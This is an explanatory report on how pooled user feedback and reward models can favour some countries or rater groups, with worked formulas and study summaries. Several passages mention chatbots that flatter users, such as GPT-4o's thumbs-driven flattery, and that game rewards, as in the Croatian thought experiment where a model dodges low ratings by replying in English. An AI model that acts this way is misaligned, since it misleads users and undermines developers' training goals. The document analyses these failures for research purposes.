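| Secular or Western framing | 28% | 33% | 6% |
| Excessive neutrality | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Scriptural or factual error | 6% | 6% | 29% |

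Gemini and Fanar earned the same average rating but lost points for different reasons. Raters objected to Gemini's answers for treating questions they considered settled as open to debate, and to Fanar's for misquoting verses or inventing sayings of the Prophet. Correcting Fanar's errors would improve its ratings everywhere, but making Gemini less neutral might lower its ratings in other countries. The study didn't test this, because it had no raters from outside the Arab world. Its raters were also judging what suits an Arabic-speaking audience, which may differ from what they personally want.

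Conflicts like these may be rare in everyday use. Most of the prompts came from the logs of an Arabic chatbot. Its users had flagged 2,774 of several hundred thousand prompts, less than 1%, for culturally inappropriate answers. Many offended users probably didn't report the answers, so the true share could be much higher. But a low share would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that preferences on everyday requests looked similar across countries.

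Arabic speakers also disagreed with one another. Each rater's scores correlated at 0.66 with the average of the other two, well below the agreement in CARE. On the most contested answers, some raters gave a 1 and others a 5, and both sides had coherent reasons. Treating Arabic speakers as having a single preference would therefore misrepresent many of them too.

### Severity scales

When people rate harm, it is especially hard to tell whether they disagree or just use the scale differently. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), women gave AI-generated images an average harm score of 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, while men gave 0.85. Women may have seen more harm in the images, or they may have chosen higher numbers for the same amount of harm.

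Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed measures that help to separate these explanations. They applied them to the image ratings from *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), whose raters lived in Britain and the United States. Trained raters following written guidelines had also labeled each image safe or unsafe. For each group of ordinary raters, the researchers measured two things:

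- **Ordering:** whether an image with a higher score was more likely to be one that the trained raters called unsafe.
- **Discrimination:** whether unsafe images got higher scores than safe ones.

Latinx and East Asian raters discriminated between safe and unsafe images about as well as other groups, but had the lowest results for ordering. They came close to giving safe images a 0 and unsafe ones a 1, 2 or 3 in no particular order. Among East Asian raters, an image scored 3 wasn't consistently more likely to be unsafe than one scored 1. A developer could use their ratings to separate safe images from unsafe ones, but shouldn't assume that a 3 means much more harm than a 1.

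The results changed when the researchers replaced the trained raters' labels with the scores of all the other ordinary raters, and Black raters then scored lowest on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd's judgment may not reflect how historically marginalized groups see harm. A group can therefore appear to use the scale badly just because it disagrees with the majority. The results compare ethnic groups within two countries, so they don't show how people in Japan or Mexico use such a scale.

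### Disagreement between and within countries

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured how much culture explains in eight datasets of safety ratings, including PRISM. They sorted raters into cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar values and histories, such as Latin America or Protestant Europe. For ratings on a numerical scale, their model was

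$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{zone}(i)} + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s score for item $j$, $\beta_0$ is a baseline and $\beta_{\text{zone}(i)}$ is the shift shared by everyone in the rater's zone. The term $u_i$ is the rater's own tendency to score high or low, $v_j$ is the item's tendency to receive high or low scores, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. If culture explained most of the difference between raters, adding zones to the model would greatly reduce the variation in $u_i$.

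Accounting for raters' zones reduced the variation between them by only about 5% on average. The reduction ranged from 0.4% to 18% across the eight datasets and was 1.4% in PRISM. Accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity together reduced it by about as much. Most of the variation was therefore between people in the same zone.

But this model measures only each zone's offset, so it can't distinguish stricter standards from a habit of choosing higher numbers. It also can't detect conflicts between zones whose raters object to different things but give the same average rating, like groups A and C in the first table.

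Saakyan and colleagues looked for items that only one cultural group would consider unsafe. They divided countries into four groups by whether their values were more traditional or secular, and more focused on survival or self-expression. About 10% of items fit this description. One was an angry comment about the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries considered it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did.

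The 10% figure is rough because an item could qualify on very few votes, such as when two of three raters in one group called it unsafe and none of three in any other group did. With a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%. These datasets also focus on offensive or risky material, so cultures would probably disagree less often about ordinary chatbot requests.

National differences look much larger when researchers combine many answers from each person. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier on the value-survey answers of 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It identified a person's country 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is compatible with the finding that most disagreement is within countries, because dozens of questions together can identify a person's country even if each question separates countries only slightly. Response style may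 also have helped, because the classifier received the exact option each person chose, and a habit of choosing the midpoint could indicate that someone was Japanese, whatever the question.

Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn survey answers into about 500,000 artificial preference comparisons, then trained country-specific chatbots on them. In a test with 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, participants judged these chatbots' answers more typical of their country's values than other models' answers. But people may not want the answer they consider typical of their country, especially if they disagree with most people there. A separate chatbot for each country could handle some conflicts over religion or family better than a single global one, but it would leave most disagreements between individuals unresolved.

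### Enthusiasm for AI

People may also rate a chatbot highly because they like AI in general. Someone excited by the technology might rate a mediocre answer higher than a skeptic would. If enthusiasm for AI differs between countries, ratings could differ too, even when people want the same answers and use the scale in the same way.

Attitudes toward AI differ between countries. In Britain, 62% of people say products and services that use AI make them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. 29% of Britons say these products excite them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds the most optimism in Southeast Asia and more skepticism in North America and Europe.

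Response style may also affect the results of these surveys. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide and that often the same people feel both. Many probably have mixed feelings, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would produce the same pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), Malaysia is among the Southeast Asian countries where more than 80% of people expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and earlier surveys on other subjects found high acquiescence there.

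National attitudes toward AI may not match those of a country's chatbot users. In a skeptical country, chatbot users may be mostly enthusiasts, so their ratings could be as favorable as those from an optimistic country. A developer could check by asking a sample of users in each country how they feel about AI and having them all rate the same answers. Pairwise comparisons remove most of the effect of these attitudes, just as they remove most of the difference between generous and strict raters.

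## What one reward signal does with many groups of raters

Pooling puts strict raters, restrained raters, silent users and people with unusual tastes into one reward signal. A simple model of a single rating makes it possible to work out what happens to each of them. When someone in group $g$ rates answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the rating is

$$s = a_g + b_g\,u_g(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $u_g(x,y)$ is how satisfied the group is with the answer, $a_g$ is the group's offset, $b_g$ is its slope and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Acquiescence mainly raises the offset. Extreme responding raises the slope, and midpoint responding lowers it. If two groups both have a satisfaction of 1 with an answer, a group with an offset of 3 and a slope of 1 rates it 4 on average, while a group with an offset of 2.5 and a slope of 0.6 rates it 3.1.

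The model assumes that satisfaction has the same units in every group, which ratings alone can't confirm. If a group's ratings vary little, its members may be restrained raters, or they may not care much which answer they get.

A reward model that learns to predict these ratings gives each answer an average:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_g p(g \mid x,y)\,\big[a_g + b_g\,u_g(x,y)\big]$$

The weight $p(g \mid x,y)$ is group $g$'s share of the ratings for that prompt and answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that least-squares regression, which minimizes the squared prediction error, produces this kind of average when the data omit something that affected the ratings, such as who gave them. Whether offsets and slopes affect the chatbot depends on how the weights change with the prompt and the answer.

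### When the prompt reveals the group

A prompt in Korean almost always comes from a Korean speaker, so nearly all the ratings of its answers come from one group. The difference in reward between two answers to that prompt is then

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = b_g\,\big[u_g(x,y_1) - u_g(x,y_2)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning makes some answers to a prompt more likely at the expense of others, so an offset that raises or lowers all their rewards equally has no effect. If raters in one country score every answer one point lower than everyone else, they get the same chatbot as if they had scored every answer one point higher.

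The slope doesn't cancel, and it matters because training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write the goal as the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new model's answers differ from the old one's. The model that best meets this goal multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of one answer over another become

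$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,b_g[u_g(x,y_1) - u_g(x,y_2)]/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, people in two countries prefer the first by one unit of satisfaction, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. In a country with a slope of 1, the chatbot ends up giving the preferred answer 88% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, it does so 77% of the time. People in the second country want the answer just as much, but their restrained ratings leave them with a chatbot closer to the starting model.

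Some training methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), largely remove this effect. They sample several answers to each prompt, subtract the average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Since a slope of 0.6 shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor, it drops out:

$$\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r)} = \frac{b_g(u_i - \bar u)}{b_g\,\mathrm{sd}(u)} = \frac{u_i - \bar u}{\mathrm{sd}(u)}$$

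Dividing by the spread cancels only part of the difference in slope if the reward model makes errors, because the errors add to the spread but don't shrink with the slope. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a preference in the country with the flatter slope counts for 86% as much as one in the other country, compared with 60% without dividing. The slope also still has an effect if the developer adds predicted user ratings to other rewards, such as helpfulness and safety, before dividing, because ratings from the country with the steeper slope then make up more of the total. Another drawback of dividing is that it gives prompts on which all the answers are about equally good the same weight as prompts on which the choice matters.

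The number of ratings affects how accurate the reward model is, though it doesn't appear in these formulas. With only a few hundred ratings in a language, the reward model relies on patterns it learned from other languages, which partly reflect other people's tastes. The chatbot also uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one group's prompts can change the answers other groups get. The mentions of goblins that OpenAI traced to its "Nerdy" personality spread this way.

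### Thumbs and probabilities

For a thumbs-up button, the same model applies to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a thumbs-up divided by the probability of a thumbs-down:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{up})}{P(\text{down})} = a_g + b_g\,u_g(x,y)$$

If the developer uses the log-odds as the reward, the offset cancels as before. If the developer uses the probability itself, a better answer gains less reward from generous raters, because their probabilities are already close to 100%. Suppose a better answer raises the log-odds of a thumbs-up by 1 in two countries. In the stricter country, the weaker answer gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time and the better one 80%, a gain of 20 percentage points. In the more generous country, the rates are 95% and 98%, a gain of only 3 points. The offset has become a difference in slope, and the stricter country has more than six times the effect on the chatbot.

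Nie and colleagues noticed that their models for predicting thumbs ratings at Meta gave too much weight to the user's mood in the previous turn and too little to the latest answer. The previous turn is the same for every candidate answer, so its direct effect should cancel like an offset when candidates are compared. But a reward model that predicts ratings mainly from the user's mood has learned little about which answer is better.

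### When the prompt doesn't reveal the group

An English prompt about baking bread could come from Ohio, Lagos or Mumbai. If each group's share of the ratings is the same for every answer to it, the offsets again cancel, but the reward now mixes the groups' preferences:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \sum_g p_g\,b_g\,\big[u_g(x,y_1) - u_g(x,y_2)\big]$$

Each group's influence is therefore proportional to its number of ratings multiplied by its slope. With $n_g$ ratings from group $g$, its share of the influence is

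$$w_g = \frac{n_g b_g}{\sum_h n_h b_h}$$

The table works this out for two invented groups whose members each have 100 conversations.

| | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Feedback rate | 2% | 0.5% | |
| Ratings | 80 | 30 | 27% |
| Slope | 1 | 0.6 | |
| Ratings × slope | 80 | 18 | 18% |

Group B has most of the users but less than a fifth of the influence. The main cause is its lower feedback rate, which cuts B's influence relative to A's to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Its flatter slope then cuts what remains by 40%.

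Suppose group A prefers chatty answers and group B prefers formal ones. If every user counted equally, the formal style would win if B's preference were more than two-thirds as strong as A's. In the pooled reward, B's preference has to be more than 4.4 times as strong as A's. If both groups prefer the same style, B still gets the style it prefers despite its low influence.

Many prompts give partial clues about which group the writer belongs to. A question about school fees in rupees is more likely to come from India than one about bread, so a reward model can give Indian ratings more weight when it scores the answers. When a prompt has no such clues, groups that share a language with a much larger group lose the most influence. Speakers of a small language lose less, because almost every prompt they write identifies their group.

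### The Croatian story

That protection can fail if the chatbot's answer changes which group the reward model associates with the conversation. The difference between two rewards then includes an extra term:

$$\sum_g \big[p(g \mid x,y_1) - p(g \mid x,y_2)\big]\,a_g$$

This term is zero when the same mix of raters scores every answer to a prompt. Otherwise, the chatbot can raise its reward by writing answers that resemble the ones generous raters usually score.

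One example is a story circulating among AI developers that a GPT model stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users gave its answers more thumbs-down than other users did. The story is unconfirmed, but it works well as a thought experiment. An early trace is a Hacker News link to a post on X, titled "GPT model stopped speaking Croatian" and dated about May 2025, which survives on frontpage, a copy of the site's listings. The translation company Ciklopea repeats the downvote explanation on its blog, calling it "a popular story" and naming no source.

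Suppose Croatian and English speakers are equally satisfied, but Croatian conversations get a thumbs-up 60% of the time and English ones 80%. In nearly all the training data, the prompt and answer are in the same language, so the reward model can't learn whether low ratings go with Croatian prompts or Croatian answers. If it attributes the whole gap to the prompts, the gap doesn't affect how it ranks answers to the same prompt. If it attributes the whole gap to the answers, replying in English to a Croatian prompt raises the predicted rating by 20 percentage points. A linear model with the usual penalty on large coefficients would split the gap evenly, so switching to English would raise the predicted rating by 10 points.

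How much training changes the model's replies depends on $\lambda$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model replies to Croatian prompts in English 1% of the time, training raises this to 7% with $\lambda$ at 0.05 and to 60% with $\lambda$ at 0.02. Croatian speakers would presumably hate these replies, but the starting model gave so few of them that the reward model has hardly any ratings to learn this from. The thumbs-down ratings would arrive only after the company had released the new version.

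Croatian speakers may also have had good reason to complain. Ciklopea describes chatbots that mix South Slavic languages, for example by putting a Serbian word in Cyrillic letters into a Croatian sentence. Whether Croatian users are strict or the answers are bad, the reward model can learn that Croatian text gets low ratings. Switching languages is then an easier way to avoid low ratings than writing better Croatian.

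Meta's reward model similarly scored English answers to Hindi prompts too high. But it learned mainly from pairwise comparisons, so strict ratings from Hindi speakers probably didn't cause this.

### When the answer affects who rates

Offsets can also return when some answers attract more ratings than others. Let $q$ be the share of users an answer satisfies, $t_s$ the feedback rate of satisfied users and $t_d$ that of dissatisfied ones. Among the ratings the developer receives,

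$$\log\frac{P(\text{up})}{P(\text{down})} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{t_s}{t_d}$$

If satisfied people in one country tend to give no feedback, the last term is lower there. But it is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the prompt reveals the country.

Differences in how readily people rate don't cancel out when they depend on the kind of answer. Suppose a clarifying question and a complete answer each satisfy 70% of users, and dissatisfied users rate each 7% of the time. Satisfied users rate the complete answer 12% of the time but the clarifying question only 2% of the time, because they are still waiting for the answer. Thumbs-up then make up 80% of ratings for the complete answer and 40% for the clarifying question, although both satisfy the same share of users.

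Hearts have the same problem. Han and colleagues found that users gave hearts to farewells, encouraging messages, and factual answers they seemed to think were correct. The researchers' reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so they considered it useful only for improving tone or style. A user who sends a heart for a correct answer may therefore be rewarding its tone instead.

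When an answer that gets no feedback counts as a negative, the same proportional improvement raises the reward more in countries where users give feedback more often. Suppose a warmer answer doubles the number of hearts in two countries, from 1 to 2 per 1,000 answers in one and from 0.5 to 1 in the other. If the reward is the predicted probability of a heart, the warmer answer gains twice as much in the first country, even though the prompt reveals where the user is. Using the logarithm of the probability would make the gains equal.

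An answer can also change the mix of countries among its raters. Suppose people in country A give a thumbs-up 80% of the time and people in country B 60% of the time, whichever of two answers they see. If each country supplies half of the first answer's ratings, that answer gets 70% thumbs-up. If the second answer contains a joke that draws more raters from A, so that they supply 90% of its ratings, it gets 78%. The reward model would score the second answer higher, although nobody in either country prefers it.

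### Training directly on thumbs

Developers can also train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without a separate reward model. *KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, introduced a method that needs only answers labelled good or bad. Training makes the good answers more likely than they were in the starting model and the bad ones less likely. The updates weaken once an answer's probability has moved far from a reference level. The method estimates this level from a batch of examples, not separately for each user or country.

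If an answer gets a thumbs-up with probability $p$, the average push on it is proportional to

$$w_{\text{up}}\,p - w_{\text{down}}\,(1-p)$$

where the developer chooses the two weights. With both set to 1, the push is positive when more than half of the ratings are thumbs-up and negative when fewer are. The table shows the push at the start of training in two invented countries that prefer the same answer equally strongly.

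| | Thumbs-up for better answer | Thumbs-up for worse answer | Push on better | Push on worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous country | 85% | 65% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Strict country | 45% | 25% | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The gap between the two pushes is 0.4 in both countries. The chatbot would shift toward the better answer in both if these were the only possible answers, but it can always write something else. In the strict country, training pushes down both answers, which raises the probability of answers nobody has rated, including ones in another language. KTO could therefore produce the Croatian result without a reward model that confuses prompts with answers.

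Choosing training examples from the pool can make offsets matter even more. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes KTO experiments in which a language model played the user and scored the chatbot. Models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally, so the researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Suppose a developer did this with scores from two equally large and equally satisfied countries, and the scores followed bell curves one standard deviation apart. About 89% of the thumbs-up would come from the more generous country and 89% of the thumbs-down from the stricter one, so the chatbot would learn what to do mostly from the first and what to avoid mostly from the second.

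### Pairwise comparisons and the Borda count

In a pairwise comparison, the offset cancels within each person's judgment, so the mix of raters can't reintroduce it. The slope remains, but it now measures how consistently people pick the answer they prefer. If someone prefers an answer by one unit of satisfaction, the Bradley–Terry formula gives them a 73% chance of choosing it when their slope is 1 and a 65% chance when it is 0.6. People who compare answers in a second language may have a flatter slope because they miss differences in tone.

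If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the slope disappears too, and each comparison counts as one vote. In the example with groups A and B, B's influence would rise from 18% to 27%, which is its share of the ratings. Comparisons don't correct for B's low feedback rate.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses one unit of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 3.2 units, but answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

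Scores could show how strongly the low-income students feel, but each group's offset and slope would also affect those scores. Developers therefore face a trade-off between scores, which mix strength of preference with response style, and comparisons, which remove much of both.

With more than two answers, the result depends on a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election under this rule, a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks below them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same way, by the average probability that each answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

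*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to pick an answer that beats every other one head-to-head. For example, if people who supply 60% of the comparisons rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and those who supply the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X, then X beats both Y and Z head-to-head, but Y has the highest Borda count.

| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
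|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Although X beats both Y and Z, Y has the highest average. This may be a good outcome, since Y is nobody's last choice. But Y comes first only because the comparisons include Z, which everyone considers worse than Y. Without Z, X would win 60% to 40%. A developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore determine which group's preference wins, even if the number of raters and their preferences stay the same.

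The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and Z's would rise to 50%, so X would win. A few scattered users couldn't change the result this way, but a large or organized group might.

Pooled comparisons don't always fail. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model ranks answers by average satisfaction if the differences between raters are random, independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Problems arise with answers that matter far more to some people than to others, like the one about the grant. Voting theory is also an imperfect guide to training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's argument that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write an unlimited number of answers and changes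 as developers collect more data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what can happen when two sets of raters want different things. They used real comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, without labels showing which standard applied to each pair. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

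| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model judged helpfulness almost as well as the model trained only on helpfulness, but it scored the harmful answer higher about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness. The two halves of the data differed because the raters had different instructions, and raters from two countries would rarely disagree so sharply. Still, pooling reduced the model's agreement with one set of raters much more than with the other, although each supplied half of the data.

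### How far the average can fall

Gölz and colleagues measure the harm to users as a whole. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction any chatbot could achieve and the average satisfaction the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average satisfaction they could have had.

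In their analysis, satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1, and people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula with a slope of $\beta$, the same for everyone. When each person makes one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

for some population, if there are enough possible answers. With $\beta$ at 5, someone who gets full satisfaction from one answer and none from another picks the first 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. Even with unlimited comparisons, the chatbot may achieve only about 40% of the possible average.

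The reason is that a strong preference wins only slightly more comparisons than a moderate one. Suppose 20% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from answer A and nothing from the others. The other 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the other answers. With $\beta$ at 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as do the others, so the data don't favor it. But A's average satisfaction is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other answer.

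RLHF can do worse than this bound. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 6.4 when $\beta$ is 5. With a limit on how far the chatbot may move from that model, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues prove this using an example with three possible answers, and the table gives a numerical version.

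| | Share of users | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose A and B are almost always compared with C, which most people love. With $\beta$ at 5, A beats C in 3.2% of comparisons and B beats C in 3.6%, because the minority strongly prefers B. The reward model therefore scores B above A, even though 71% of people would choose A over B.

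This does no harm if the chatbot can learn to give answer C. But if the starting model almost never writes C and has to stay close to its old behavior, the trained chatbot will give B rather than A. Average satisfaction is then 0.03 instead of 0.19. A group with only 3% of the users determines the result because of which answers the developer compared, even though the group sends no more feedback than anyone else.

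Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this problem. It searches for a chatbot that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other chatbot within the permitted distance from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the bound that applies to every method, about 2.5 in this example.

They also warn about public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for one of two unnamed models. The site fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, so the top-ranked chatbot may not be the one that satisfies visitors most on average. It also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could make the problem worse.

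These are all worst-case results, so we can infer little from them about how large the loss is for an actual population. The extreme result for RLHF also requires the compared answers to differ greatly from those the starting model normally writes. Developers often collect comparisons of the model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how high the distortion can be when the compared answers exactly match what the starting model normally writes.

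## Does pooled feedback favor the largest or most vocal groups?

The claim that it does rests on four premises:

1. Groups differ in which answers they prefer.
2. Some groups have more influence on the pool, because they have more users, rate more often or rate more forcefully.
3. The reward signal carries this inequality into the scores it gives.
4. The signal is strong enough to change how the finished model behaves.

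People in different countries disagree on some subjects, such as religion and family, although most disagreement is between people in the same country. Some countries have more users than others, but companies haven't published feedback rates by country. Pooling ratings favors the larger group mainly when a prompt doesn't reveal which group the user belongs to. Showing that feedback decides whose views a chatbot reflects requires separate evidence, because the chatbot could get its values from something else. OpenAI believes that thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, but a change in tone doesn't establish that ratings have this effect on a model's views.

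### What training changed in four early chatbots

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared two small base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with four chat models trained from them: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr. These models are now several generations old, but comparing them can separate the effects of different training stages, which testing only a finished chatbot can't do.

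To test dialects, the researchers had models guess the secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses. The base models got about 5% (Llama) or 8% (Mistral) right, whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Preference tuning, the stage that uses feedback, changed accuracy much less.

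Supervised examples also explain most of the results for other languages. Tülu's developers had aimed for an English chatbot, but about 13% of its examples were not in English, and it improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, and in six of the nine languages it got worse at finding answers in a passage.

The third test compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Training moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans before training and 3.5 points less afterwards.

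Dominant American raters could have caused this shift, but the study can't confirm that they did. Of the four models, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, and the other three shifted similarly after learning from GPT-4's judgments. Meta also never released the version of Llama 2 Chat from between the two stages, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

Ryan and colleagues also examined Starling's reward model. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, the United States ranked above 99.4% of the others, behind only Morocco. For the countries that Gallup asked Americans about, the model's ranking correlated at 0.93 with a 2017 poll and at 0.85 with a 2023 poll.

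The chatbot trained with this reward model ranked countries much as the other Mistral models did, including the one that had received no further training, and didn't pick up the reward model's ranking. The researchers conclude that when preference tuning doesn't cover a subject, a model keeps the preferences it learned in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. A biased reward model is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot trained with it has the same bias.

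### Why feedback may change values so little

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' positions on 11 topics during training. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on conversations from WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. When they instead used Alpaca, a dataset of artificial examples, the probability of a neutral answer hardly increased, but the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

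Preference tuning usually had less effect. The probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.02 to 0.18, depending on the training method. Some changes were larger, such as a rise of 0.27 in supportive answers about climate change. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When they created pairs of answers with clearly different values, preference tuning did change the model's positions.

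The fourth premise therefore depends on whether the answers raters see differ in values. These answers differ far more often in length, warmth and flattery, so unequal feedback probably affects a chatbot's style more than its values.

The base model can also affect the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that a single developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

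Among ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models and found that it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Two companies that start from different base models could therefore collect the same ratings and still end up with reward models that favor different values.

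### Testing reward models on culture

M-RewardBench tests reward models in many languages, but its questions are translated from an English benchmark. It can show whether a reward model recognizes a good answer in Arabic, but not whether its scores reflect what is appropriate in an Arab country. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests for this cultural awareness. It has 8,576 prompts about everyday knowledge, values, safety and language in ten cultures. The reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

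The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%. Its scores ranged from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German, with English near the bottom at 71.5%. Across all the models, scores were higher in languages with more text available for training. Questions about values were the hardest.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then trained copies of one chatbot with 17 different reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the chatbots did on tests of cultural knowledge, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. This supports the fourth premise, because chatbots trained with better reward models tended to do better. However, the reward models also differed in their base models and training data, and the benchmark mainly rewards knowledge, such as the ability to explain a Thai idiom, which is weak evidence of which country's ratings a model learned from.

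Other audits compare reward models with people's opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that the models matched the opinions of people earning less than $30,000 better than those of some religious groups and people with more extreme politics. Low earners are not obviously the group that sends the most feedback.

A single overall score can also hide biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones. These opposite tendencies partly canceled out in the overall score. Similarly, an audit of national bias could miss a problem if it averaged a preference for American views on one subject with a preference for Indian views on another.

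### Individualist advice

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three finished chatbots: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ten prompts described personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave aging parents for a job abroad. They were in English or a local language, and many named the user's country. Two AI judges scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The study compared these scores with national attitudes in the World Values Survey, converted to the same scale.

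The chatbots' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values. It was 1.85 points more individualist for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but 0.43 points less individualist for Japan. Among the subjects, the gap was largest for women's careers after marriage (1.85 points). On whether to challenge a manager, the chatbots recommended slightly more deference than the survey values implied.

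Jeripity Venkata attributes the result for Japan to an outdated stereotype of the country as group-oriented, but the survey values explain it more simply. Japan's value is 5, the maximum, for four of the ten dilemmas, so advice on those could not have been too individualist. Nigeria's value is at or near the minimum for four. Adding each country's gap to its average survey value gives an average advice score of about 3.9 for Nigeria and 3.7 for Japan. The chatbots gave similar advice for the two countries, and most of the contrast comes from the survey values.

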